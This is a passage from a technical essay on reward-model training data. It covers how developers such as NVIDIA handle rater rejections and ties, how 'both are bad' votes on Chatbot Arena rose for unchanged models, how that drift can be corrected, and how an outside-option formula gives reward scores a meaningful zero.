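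NVIDIA then keeps the three labels that agree most, discards the pair if those labels differ by more than two points, and rounds their average to a whole number. An average of zero means the raters disagreed about which answer was slightly better, since they could not choose a tie. In 2024, 22% of pairs averaged zero, and NVIDIA left them out of training too.

This procedure weakens one piece of evidence that forced choice works. Wang and colleagues found that raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs whose answers had equal helpfulness scores, and they take this as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences than ratings. But if five raters each chose the slightly better answer by tossing a coin, at least three would always agree, and NVIDIA would keep those three. Raters who follow the rule to prefer the shorter of two equal answers will also agree with each other.

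### What dropping the pairs gains

The argument for dropping rejected pairs is that a choice between two terrible answers is often a guess. Some evidence suggests that people's weaker preferences are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They favoured the same answer in 74% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 59% where they had called it slightly better. Random choice would give 50%. A choice between two answers that the rater considers equally useless is probably at least as unstable as a slight preference.

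Filtering can also make a dataset look far more consistent. In the 2024 collection, agreement between raters was 0.49 for the original preferences, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.84 after NVIDIA removed outlying labels and pairs with wide disagreement, and to 0.88 after it removed the pairs that averaged zero. Part of this rise is automatic, because deleting disagreements increases agreement. The figures also don't isolate the effect of dropping rejected pairs.

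NVIDIA trained strong reward models despite dropping these pairs. Its best Bradley–Terry models in 2025 scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of picking the better answer from a pair, compared with previous best published results of 70.1% and 64.3%. But these tests do not measure whether a model can recognise that both answers are bad.

### What 150 rejections take with them

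Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs and reject 150. A tenth of the pairs concern a subject that the chatbots handle badly, such as time zones, and the rejections are concentrated there:

| Subject | Pairs compared | Pairs rejected | Pairs left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time zones | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Everything else | 900 | 70 | 830 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

Deleting the rejected pairs reduces the share of pairs about time zones from 10% to 2.4%, so the reward model has the fewest training examples on the subject where chatbots most need correcting. The developer also loses the evidence that raters rejected 80% of pairs on time zones and 8% of the others, because every remaining pair has a winner.

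Dropping rejected pairs removes the prompts on which both answers failed. A wrong answer about time zones stays in the data if it was paired with a right one, and the reward model can learn from that comparison. When the model scores answers to prompts like the ones removed, it can only generalise from easier cases.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning on prompts from the reward model's training data, so this training also left out the deleted prompts.

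In some of the 150 pairs, one bad answer may also be worse than the other. A program that stops with an error message is useless, but it is better than one that deletes the user's files. Suppose 60 of the pairs differ in this way, and raters would identify the better answer 90% of the time. In the other 90 pairs, the answers are equally useless, as in the Singapore example, where a user who needs the right time gains nothing from an answer that is off by six hours instead of eight.

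If the form made raters choose in all 150 cases, the developer would get 54 correct labels, 6 wrong ones and 90 guesses. Dropping the pairs avoids the guesses and errors but also loses the 54 correct labels. If the guesses split evenly, they would do limited harm, because they would push equally useless answers toward equal scores. If raters instead followed a rule to prefer the shorter answer, all 90 labels would favour brevity. The value of these forced choices therefore depends partly on the instructions for breaking ties.

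A developer can't use the separate helpfulness scores to order two rejected answers that both score 1. Ordering other rejected pairs this way may also work poorly, since Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that preferences derived from ratings were comparatively poor training data for Bradley–Terry models. They suspect that people judge answers differently when they rate them one at a time.

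The ratings are more useful for learning how good an answer is. NVIDIA also trained reward models to predict the helpfulness ratings, and recommends these models for discarding answers below a fixed standard. Its best Bradley–Terry model of 2024 gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7 on one benchmark, and those scores were meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

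Training on ratings first and preferences second worked best. That model scored 93.7% on RewardBench, an older test of reward models, compared with 92.7% for a model trained only on preferences. NVIDIA therefore has ratings as another source of information about quality when it deletes rejected pairs, unlike a developer who collects only preferences.

### Recording a tie instead

Some developers keep pairs without a winner and record them as ties. The simplest method counts a tie as half a win for each answer. Two older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties their own probability. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes both extensions.

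Rao and Kupper proposed theirs in 1967. They assumed that a judge cannot perceive very small differences, and calls a tie when the difference is below some threshold $\eta$. With $\nu = e^{\eta}$, the probabilities are

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\nu e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\nu e^{r_B})(e^{r_B}+\nu e^{r_A})}.$$

In 1970, Davidson instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two answers' chances of winning, meaning the square root of their product. If a constant $k$ sets how common ties are, then

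$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+k\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{k\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+k\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}.$$

Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's model both reduce to the Bradley–Terry model when ties are impossible, which happens at $\nu = 1$ in the first and $k = 0$ in the second. In Davidson's model, the odds of A being preferred over B stay at $e^{r_A}$ to $e^{r_B}$ however common ties are, as the independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. In Rao and Kupper's model, those odds depend on how common ties are.

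A tie is evidence that two answers have close scores. Answers with equal scores tie half the time in both the Rao–Kupper model with $\nu = 3$ and the Davidson model with $k = 2$. If one answer leads by 3, the chance of a tie falls to 11% under Rao–Kupper and 30% under Davidson.

A tie is not evidence about how high the two scores are. As in the Bradley–Terry formula, adding the same number $c$ to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the Rao–Kupper tie formula by $e^{2c}$, and of Davidson's by $e^{c}$. Recording "both terrible" as a tie therefore gives the reward model exactly the same training signal as a tie between two excellent answers.

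Recording a tie can also train the reward model on a false comparison, which is worse than discarding the label. Suppose the model correctly gives a useless program a score of −2 and one that deletes files a score of −4. A rater rejects both, and the developer records a tie. Training then pulls the two scores together, as if the destructive program were no worse than the useless one. Dropping the pair would leave the gap unchanged, and treating the label as a rejection of both, as Sparrow's developers did, would lower both scores.

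NVIDIA's published code handles pairs whose labels average zero in another way when it prepares data for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO calculates scores from the chatbot's own probabilities and otherwise uses the Bradley–Terry loss. For these pairs, NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* enters the first answer as both the winner and the loser. The gap between the two scores is then always zero, so the loss stays at 0.69 and the chatbot learns nothing from the pair, which is much the same as dropping it.

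### What experiments with ties found

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether developers were right to discard ties. It cites Meta as an example of the usual practice, because Meta discarded pairs of similar answers when it trained its Llama 3 models with DPO.

For one experiment, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Ordinary DPO cannot represent a tie, so Chen and colleagues entered the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner. Adding these tied pairs worsened results on two translation tasks and on summarising online posts. When the researchers replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with Rao–Kupper's or Davidson's, they could add the ties without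 this loss. The trained models also stayed closer to the starting model.

These ties came from similar scores rather than from people declaring a tie. Two equally poor translations counted as a tie, as did two equally good ones, so the experiment could not show what happens when raters use a tie to reject both answers.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, asked what a reward model learns if raters see some answers as tied but must choose one. They assumed that raters follow the Rao–Kupper model and pick at random when they see a tie. Suppose the model's tie parameter $\nu$ is 3 and answer A's true reward is 1 higher than answer B's. Raters would prefer A 47.5% of the time and see a tie 41.5% of the time. With half of the ties going to A, it would win 68.3% of forced choices, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices would estimate a reward difference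 of only 0.77.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, forced choice always shrinks the gap in this way but never reverses the order. Counting each tie as half a win shrinks the gap by the same amount on average. In their experiments, the tie model worked better than Bradley–Terry, but the labels came from language models because few datasets included ties from human raters. If HelpSteer's raters followed the rule about shorter answers, they would violate the assumption that raters choose randomly between tied answers. Training on their ties would then make the reward model favour shorter answers, as well as distorting the gaps.

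The simple tie formulas fit real votes poorly. Ameli and colleagues applied both formulas to data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots and can vote "both are bad". With one constant for all pairs of chatbots, errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the constant vary by pair cut the errors by a factor of about 100. How often two chatbots tie therefore depends on more than how close their overall scores are. One possible reason is that two weak chatbots tie when both fail, while two strong ones tie when both succeed.

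Some more recent work still discards ties. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied how many votes it takes to show that one model is better than another, and discarded ties because they favour neither side. Lee found that ties were concentrated among closely matched models, which supports the basic idea behind both formulas. Including ties made the models look more similar and increased the number of votes needed to tell them apart. This is a good reason to leave ties out when testing which model is better, but a reward model also has to learn when two answers are equally good.

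### Labelling forms in 2025 and 2026

Developers still disagree about which verdicts to offer. HelpSteer3's form has a reject option but no tie, while *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a form with a tie but no reject option. In that study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal facts about them. They could call either answer much better or slightly better, or choose "about the same".

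After quality checks, 821 judgments remained, and 148 of them (18%) were ties. The researchers trained and tested their reward model on only the 291 pairs with a clear preference, about a third of the total. Someone who disliked both answers could pick a winner or click "about the same", and could explain why in an optional note.

A form could also put "both bad" and "cannot judge" on a single button. NVIDIA kept these apart on its form but merged them in its published figure for 2024, which counts rejected and skipped tasks together. The three arrangements lose different information:

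| Options when there is no winner | What the labels cannot show |
|---|---|
| Reject both, but no tie | Whether a slight preference is really a tie, and which rejected answer is worse |
| "About the same", but no rejection | Whether the tied answers are good or bad |
| "Both bad or cannot judge" on one button | Whether the answers failed or the rater lacked the knowledge to compare them |

Collecting more labels with the same form would not recover this information. If raters press the combined button for 150 of 1,000 pairs, the developer cannot tell whether to improve the chatbot or find raters who know the subject better.

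## Chatbot Arena: "both are bad" votes rose for models that had not changed

Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", so its votes can distinguish two good answers from two bad ones. The site has also published its rejections, whereas NVIDIA deleted its own. Some models stayed on the site unchanged for months, so researchers can check whether voters kept holding them to the same standard.

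### Four buttons and no definition of "bad"

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in April 2023, and a company now runs it as Arena. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models. The visitor can then vote for either answer, call a tie or choose "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote.

Voters are unpaid, and the company formerly called LMArena told them there was "no pressure to vote" when they were unsure. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models.

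The site's founders chose comparisons because they thought it would be hard to get so many strangers to follow one grading standard. The "both are bad" button brings that problem back, because voters who use it are judging the responses against a standard. Chiang and colleagues describe the button only as an option for people who are unsure, so voters have to supply their own standard.

Voters can also give only one verdict per comparison. Someone who thinks A is bad and B is worse can truthfully choose "A is better" or "both are bad", and the log won't show that they also agreed with the other option. Voters have little to gain from rejecting both answers tactically. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the site draws new models after any vote, so rejecting both answers brings no better replacements than picking a winner does.

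### How the ranking counts a rejection

The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, using one score per model instead of one per answer. Ameli and colleagues write that the 2024 method counted a tie as half a win for each model. It also counted "both are bad" votes as ties.

This squeezes the scores together as rejections become more common. Suppose A and B meet 100 times, and A always gets three decisive votes (votes that name a winner) for each one that B gets:

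| A wins | B wins | Both are bad | A's share, with half wins | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 45 | 15 | 40 | 65% | 0.62 |

A stays ahead throughout, but the gap shrinks by over 40% although voters who pick a winner favour A as strongly as before.

The order of the models hardly depends on any of this, but the size of the gaps does, at least between closely related models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million votes and found that votes between two versions of one model are more one-sided than the models' overall scores predict. With Davidson's tie formula, the excess was 43% if only plain ties counted as ties, but 21% if "both are bad" votes counted too. So an estimate of how clearly an update beats its predecessor depends partly on whether "both are bad" votes are treated as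 ties.

Arena probably still uses the half-win rule. Its *FAQ* says that the ranking still uses Bradley–Terry. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers July 2025 to October 2026, lists many changes of method but none to how Arena counts ties or rejections.

One change did reduce the role of rejections. In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from the 10% of ordinary one-model chats that it had begun turning into comparisons. It leaves out comparisons where the user skips the vote, so every counted vote from these chats is for one of the two answers, and a user who dislikes both and skips has no effect on the ranking.

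Others who use the data score "both are bad" votes differently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database built from Arena votes, scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and either a loss or a "both are bad" vote as 0. Anyone who reads those scores as plain comparisons could credit one of the two rejected models with a win.

### The same models, judged for over a year

People often complain that a chatbot has got worse, but in ordinary use it is difficult to tell whether the company has changed the model or users have become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, separated the two by looking only at models that should not change. These were dated versions that a company offers as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, and models whose weights anyone can download. They excluded 23 model names that could refer to a changing model, which left 1,260,967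 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

Their account of a vote is simple. If $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the qualities of the two answers as the voter perceives them, and $r$ is the voter's acceptance threshold, the voter presses "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r.$$

Rejections of the same two models can therefore rise because $r$ goes up, because voters read more closely and notice more faults, or because the answers are worse for the prompts people now write. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" in the first two cases.

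They could not simply track the rejection rate for the whole site, because the models on it kept improving. Instead they estimated the trend within each pair:

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta\,\text{Months}_t + \varepsilon_{ipt}.$$

The left side is 1 if vote $i$ on pair $p$ at time $t$ is a rejection and 0 otherwise. $\alpha_p$ gives each pair its own baseline rejection rate, which accounts for how good the two models are, and $\varepsilon_{ipt}$ is the residual. The coefficient of interest is $\beta$, the monthly change in the rejection rate for the same two models.

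The rejection rate for models that had not changed rose by an estimated 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), and averaged 17.1%. For January to August 2024 alone, the rise was 1.91 points a month.

Most pairs did not last long enough to show the whole rise. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and half of them went to pairs that were on the site for about two months or less, so the long trend combines many short, overlapping ones. The rise can also be checked without a regression, using fourteen pairs that each had at least 50 votes in May–October 2023 and again in February–August 2024. The rejection rate rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average, so the rate rose by about 1.5 points a month.

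Among pairs judged over at least six months, which were mostly older open models, the rise was 1.10 points a month. The increase itself looks secure, but its exact rate is less certain.

The site's overall rejection rate showed none of this. It was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period the models improved enough that one drawn at random from the August 2024 comparisons would be expected to score 78% against one drawn from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win.

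### The order held while the threshold rose

If voters had merely become careless, or worse at telling answers apart, the stronger model in a pair should have won less often. In 2024 it did not:

| January to August 2024 | Average | Change per month |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.2% | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.5% | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.3% | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.5% | 0.00 points |

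"Stronger" means having the higher Bradley–Terry rating over the whole period, and the last row leaves out pairs with nearly equal ratings. The margin of error allows a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over those roughly seven months, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

A rising threshold could have changed the order of the models. It removes some comparisons from the decisive votes, and if most of those had had an obvious winner, the stronger model's share of the remaining votes would have fallen. The share stayed flat. As "none" became more popular, it took votes from both models in proportion to their shares, as the independence of irrelevant alternatives predicts. This is somewhat reassuring after the consumer experiments, where the option sometimes drew much more from one product than from another. But those experiments compared forms with and without the option,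 while Arena's voters had it throughout. The flat share is also an average, which could mask offsetting shifts in individual pairs.

The 2023 data are less consistent. In the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. From December it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. The evidence for a stable order therefore covers only 2024. That evidence depends little on how ratings treat ties and rejections, since ratings that exclude both correlate at 0.999 with ratings that count them as half wins.

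### Harder prompts, altered models and a changing website

The comparison within pairs holds the models fixed, but the prompts, the way companies ran the models and the website could all have changed. Chen and colleagues tested each of these:

| Possible cause | Test | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Adjust for language, code, maths and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 points |
| Harder prompts | Keep only easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 points |
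| Altered models | Keep only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 points |
| Altered models | Keep only models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 points |
| Website changes | Measure trends only between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 points |
| Website changes | Measure trends only between any two changes to the page | 1.03 points |

The most plausible alternative explanation is that prompts got harder, because people who learn what a chatbot can do tend to ask more of it. The difficulty tags help check this because a single language model assigned all of them afterwards, using the same criteria for a 2023 prompt as for a 2024 one. But tags are a crude summary of what someone wanted, and the log contains no prompt text. The best test would follow identical prompts over time. The closest available data, a subset of prompts that recur often, showed a rise of 1.61 points,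 but there were too few votes for the result to be statistically significant.

The researchers also asked how much unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter to explain the rise. The recorded features explain about 2% of the variation in votes within pairs. Assume the unrecorded features are as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones. If all the features together explained 10% of the variation, the rise after accounting for them would be 0.98 points a month. It would disappear only if they explained 23%. Prompts could therefore account for a good part of the trend, but probably not all of it.

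A company can also change how it runs a fixed model, for example by using new hidden instructions or a lower length limit. Such changes usually alter how much the model writes. Only 8 of the 40 models checked passed a strict test for stable answer length, but rejections still rose when two of those 8 were compared. The test would miss a change that made answers worse without changing their length, but to explain the rise, such a change would have to affect many companies' models at about the same time.

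The website explanation is easier to test because the code for the voting page is public. Programmers made 56 changes to it in this period, 11 of them major. The rejection rate shifted by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, at the major changes, and by the same amount on 36 dates chosen for comparison.

On 7 August 2024, a week before the log ends, daily traffic rose from about 5,800 comparisons to 7,500, and the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs jumped by 8.7 points. Voters' standards would not rise that much overnight, so probably either different people were voting or something on the site had changed. Excluding that week, the overall trend is a rise of 1.56 points a month.

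### Returning voters and first-time voters

The August surge points to the remaining alternative explanation, a change in who votes. Early users might have been enthusiasts and later ones sceptics. If that fully explained the rise in rejections, individual voters would not reject both answers more often over time.

"Both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 voters seen over at least a month, who made up 6% of all voters but cast 29% of the votes. A stricter comparison, limited to people who had judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, found a rise of 2.30 points (standard error 0.68) from 11,642 votes.

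New voters also became more likely to choose "both are bad". In an analysis of only each person's first recorded vote, someone who arrived a month later was 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject the same pair. By August 2024, the difference from May 2023 was 11.6 points. Practice on the site cannot explain this increase, because these people had not voted there before.

The log identifies voters by a scrambled form of their network address, which is an unreliable way to tell people apart. People in an office may share one address, and one person may have several, so some of the "same voters" are different people and some "first votes" are not first. The results for newcomers could also reflect a change in the kind of person who arrives. Still, the two tests have different flaws and both show a rise, so a change in who votes is unlikely to be the full explanation.

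The reason people became pickier is less clear. Better chatbots may have raised their expectations. If so, the effect is slow, because voters who saw a strong model in one comparison were no harsher in the next. But the average quality of the site's models rose almost linearly over time, so the data cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over those months, such as people's reliance on chatbots for more important work.

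Voters can also give only one verdict per pair, so a voter who finds both answers bad but one clearly better must choose which judgment to report. Chen and colleagues assume that voters reject the pair whenever both answers fall below their threshold. If voters tended to press "A is better" for such pairs in 2023 and "both are bad" in 2024, rejections would rise even if no one's threshold changed. The two-step form used in the consumer surveys would rule out this explanation, and the researchers recommend recording preference and acceptability separately.

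The log ends in August 2024, and chatbots have improved a lot since then. Voters' standards may have risen too, or they may have levelled off once most answers were good enough for what people wanted.

### What the drift would do to a reward model

Arena's *How It Works* says the company shares some visitor feedback with developers to help them build better models, so votes like these can end up in training data. The decisive votes from 2024 look safe to pool, but the "both are bad" votes do not, because voters held responses to a higher standard in 2024 than in 2023.

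Suppose a developer fits one score $r$ to the better answer in a pair, with the score of "none" fixed at zero as usual:

$$P(\text{reject}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{r}}.$$

For the fourteen long-running pairs, the earlier rejection rate of 15.5% gives a score of 1.70, and the later rate of 23.3% gives 1.19. The models appear to have lost half a point even though they had not changed.

Pooling does more damage when the answers also improve. The site's overall rejection rates of 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024 translate into scores of 1.42 and 1.35, so a reward model trained only on rejections would score the newer answers slightly lower. In head-to-head comparisons, however, the newer answers have an expected score of 78%, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.27. A developer who trained on both kinds of label would give the reward model contradictory evidence about the same answers.

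A fixed cut-off has the same problem. If a system sends any answer that scores above zero, zero has to represent a particular standard. When the developer pools labels from different periods, zero represents a mix of their standards. That mix depends on how many labels came from each period, so it changes whenever the developer adds a new batch.

Raters who follow written guidelines may change their standards less than Arena's voters, who have no guidelines. Their standards could still change, though, because they too use better chatbots each year.

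### Correcting the labels with fixed reference pairs

Rejections rose across most of the unchanged models together, which makes a correction possible. Chen and colleagues took 18 fixed models with at least 10,000 votes each over four months or more. For each one they did the following:

1. They set aside every pair that included the model.
2. They used the remaining fixed pairs to estimate how much harsher voters were in each month.
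3. They subtracted that month's figure from the votes on the model's own pairs.
4. They measured whatever trend remained.

Before the correction, rejections rose by 1.40 points a month on average, and 17 of the 18 models showed a significant rise. Anyone tracking those 17 separately would have thought they were all getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one showed a significant fall. Each model's correction was estimated without its own votes, so the result is not circular.

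For example, suppose the rejection rate for a developer's chatbot rises from 20% to 25% over half a year, while the rate for the fixed reference pairs rises from 15% to 23%. The chatbot seems 5 points worse, but it is 3 points better relative to the references, whose rate rose by 8 points.

The correction works whatever caused the drift, as long as the drift affects all pairs alike, so a developer doesn't need to know whether voters or prompts changed. For the same reason, its success doesn't prove that the voters changed. Prompts that got harder for every model would also raise the share of "both are bad" votes across all pairs.

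A reward model can include the correction directly. Instead of fixing the score of "none" at zero for all time, give it a separate value $\tau_t$ for each month $t$:

$$P(\text{reject in month } t) = \frac{e^{\tau_t}}{e^{\tau_t}+e^{r}}.$$

The zero-point problem of forced choice recurs here. If no answer appears in more than one month, adding 0.5 to $\tau_t$ and to every score from that month leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we cannot tell from the labels whether raters became stricter and answers improved by the same amount, or neither changed. An answer that raters judge in both months removes this ambiguity because its score is fixed, so any change in how often they reject it must come from $\tau_t$. For the fourteen pairs, the apparent half-point drop in the answers' scores is therefore a half-point rise in the score of "none".

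A labelling project can do this better than Arena could, because it can save complete prompts and answers and mix them into the ordinary work, while Arena's fixed models kept answering new prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest saved items as a stricter anchor. They require a modest number of extra labels. At a rejection rate of about 20%, a month's estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point with 1,600 independent reference labels and 4 points with 100, which is more than two months' worth of Arena's drift. Raters would also need to see different reference items over time, or they might remember their earlier verdicts.

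A developer may not want to remove all of the drift. If people now need more from a chatbot, an answer that satisfied them in 2023 is no longer good enough, and a system deciding what to send today should use today's threshold. With reference items, the developer can put every label on one scale and set the cut-off at the current value of $\tau_t$, which makes the old labels usable without applying the old standard.

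## A reward model trained with the option to reject every answer

If raters apply a consistent standard, a developer can train a reward model on their rejections instead of deleting them or recording them as ties. Rho and Lee do this with a formula that economists use to predict what people buy when they can also buy nothing. The study of Indian voters used the same formula, with abstention in place of "none".

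### Giving "none" a score of zero

Suppose a rater sees several answers to one prompt and values answer $i$ at $v_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $v_i$ is its quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. The rater values "none" at $C + \varepsilon_0$, where $C$ is the acceptance threshold for that prompt, and takes whichever option has the highest value. Assume that the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, as the Bradley–Terry model also does. The probability of picking answer $i$ is then

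$$P(i) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{e^{C}+\sum_j e^{v_j}}.$$

Now measure every answer from the threshold, so that its score is $r_i = v_i - C$. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^C$ gives

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{r_j}}, \qquad P(\text{none}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

The 1 is $e^0$, because "none" is at the threshold and so scores zero. The loss for each label is still the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which can now be "none".

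Dividing the first formula by the second gives

$$r_i = \ln\frac{P(i)}{P(\text{none})}.$$

Each score is therefore the logarithm of a ratio that the developer can estimate from the labels. Adding a constant $c$ to every score would multiply each ratio by $e^c$ and make the scores fit the labels worse. In a forced choice the constant cancels, which is why Zhao calls the zero point arbitrary.

Rho and Lee treat an answer as acceptable if it scores above zero. When raters choose between an answer and "none", a score of 0 means that they accept the answer half the time, and a score of 1 means that they accept it 73% of the time. So "acceptable" here only means that raters are more likely to accept the answer than to reject it. A developer who wants 95% of raters to accept an answer needs a cut-off of about 2.94.

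The threshold $C$ can differ between prompts. Rho and Lee expect raters to be stricter about a factual question than about a creative task, where small flaws matter less. The model learns only the difference $v_i - C$, not $C$ itself. If a poem and a medical answer both score 1, each exceeds what raters require for its prompt by the same margin, but the two need not be equally good.

Zero has this meaning only if raters choose "none" to reject the answers. The annotation form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has a single label for "both bad" and "cannot judge". A reward model trained to treat that label as a rejection would give lower scores to answers that annotators lacked the knowledge to judge. The meaning of zero also shifts if raters become stricter over time, as Chen and colleagues found they did at Chatbot Arena.

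### What 1,000 labels contain

Take two pairs of answers, each with a gap of 1 between the scores. In the first pair the scores are 1 and 0, and in the second they are −2 and −3. If 1,000 raters judge each pair, the formula predicts:

| Scores | Pick the first | Pick the second | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 576 | 212 | 212 |
| −2 and −3 | 114 | 42 | 844 |

A forced choice would give about 731 picks to 269 in both cases, so the developer could not tell the pairs apart. With a reject option, the odds between the answers are still 2.7 to 1 in each pair, but the developer can see from the rejections that the second pair is much worse.

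However, only 156 labels for the second pair indicate which answer is better, compared with 788 for the first. The standard error of the estimated gap is 0.18 for the second, bad pair and 0.08 for the first, good pair. With 1,000 forced choices, it would be 0.07 for either. The reject option therefore loses most of the information about order when the answers are worst. Asking for a preference first and acceptance second, as some consumer surveys do, avoids this loss.

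Rho and Lee warn against deleting some of the 844 rejections to balance the data, citing 1977 work by the econometricians Manski and Lerman. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of picks to rejections, so deleting half of the rejections at random raises every score by $\ln 2 = 0.69$. An answer with a true score of −0.5 would then score 0.19 and appear acceptable. A developer who knows what fraction was deleted can subtract the error. This correction is impossible after deleting all the rejections, as NVIDIA did with HelpSteer3, because the formula's fit then keeps improving as every score rises without limit.

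Rho and Lee suggest treating the rejection rate as a measure of the chatbot's quality instead. If raters reject nearly everything, the chatbot needs more training on good examples. If they reject almost nothing, the option adds little, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model may be enough.

### How one rejection moves the scores

Training adjusts scores a little at a time, and the derivative of the loss gives the direction and strength of each adjustment. Suppose the reward model currently gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, but a rater thinks neither is acceptable. The effect depends on what the form allows and how the developer records the label:

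| Treatment of the pair | Push on the score of 2 | Push on the score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, and the rater picks the first | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| Drop the pair | 0 | 0 |
| Record a tie as half a win each | −0.23 | +0.23 |
| Outside option | −0.67 | −0.24 |

In the first three rows, the two pushes add up to zero, so the label cannot change the average of the two scores. A forced choice even raises the score of an answer the rater considers unacceptable. If the rater had picked the second answer, the pushes would have been −0.73 and +0.73. Choosing by coin toss therefore has the same average effect as a half-win tie, but with more noise.

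Only the outside option lowers both scores. Each score is pushed down by the probability the model had assigned to that answer being picked, 67% for the first and 24% for the second. These pushes are large because the model had assigned rejection only a 9% chance. If the scores were already −2 and −3, the pushes would be only −0.11 and −0.04.

This also limits the damage to the order of two bad answers. The useless program from earlier has a correct score of −2, and the program that deletes files has a correct score of −4. Recording their rejection as a tie pushes the first score down by 0.38 and the second up by 0.38. The outside option pushes them down by 0.12 and 0.02, so the gap narrows much less. In a large sample, the labels from raters who do pick a winner offset even that narrowing, provided that the formula describes the raters correctly.

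Counting a rejection as a tie is still common when ranking whole models. *RSI Arena* (2026), for example, follows Arena in counting "both are bad" as half a win for each side.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, the Sparrow paper, used this loss only for comparisons in which the rater rejected every answer. If a rater instead picks the first of two answers scored 1 and 0, Rho and Lee's formula changes the scores by +0.42 and −0.21, which raises their average. Sparrow's changes them by +0.27 and −0.27, which leaves the average the same. Sparrow's reward model could therefore lower its average score after rejections without picks ever raising it again. Including "none" in every comparison removes the need for the centring penalty that Sparrow used.

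### Where the level matters

A reward model that has learned this level will not necessarily train a better chatbot, because shifting every score for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the ideal result of standard reinforcement learning. If all the answers to a prompt are terrible, scoring them −2 and −3 instead of 1 and 0 leaves that result the same. Sparrow's training also subtracted a running average from the preference rewards, which would have removed any level common to all prompts.

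This holds only if the shift applies to every possible output, including refusals. Suppose the developer instead fixes the reward for a refusal at zero, to match "none". Suppose also that the starting model refuses 10% of the time and that $\beta$, which sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 1. The ideal trained model then refuses 3.9% of the time if all its other answers score 1, and 45% of the time if they score −2. Fixing the reward for a refusal is therefore one way to make the level of the rewards affect a chatbot's training.

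The level of a reward score matters when a system compares the score with a cut-off, for instance to decide whether to stop generating answers. Developers also use cut-offs to filter training data. During Sparrow's training, a generated reply entered the pool of conversations used for further training only if its reward passed a minimum.

A forced-choice score can be a poor guide for filtering. Developers often build comparison data by generating N answers, taking the best and pairing it with another. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs when the other answer is a fresh, independent sample. If no single answer is very likely, their result is approximately

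$$r(x,y) \approx (N-1)\ln F(x,y) + c(x),$$

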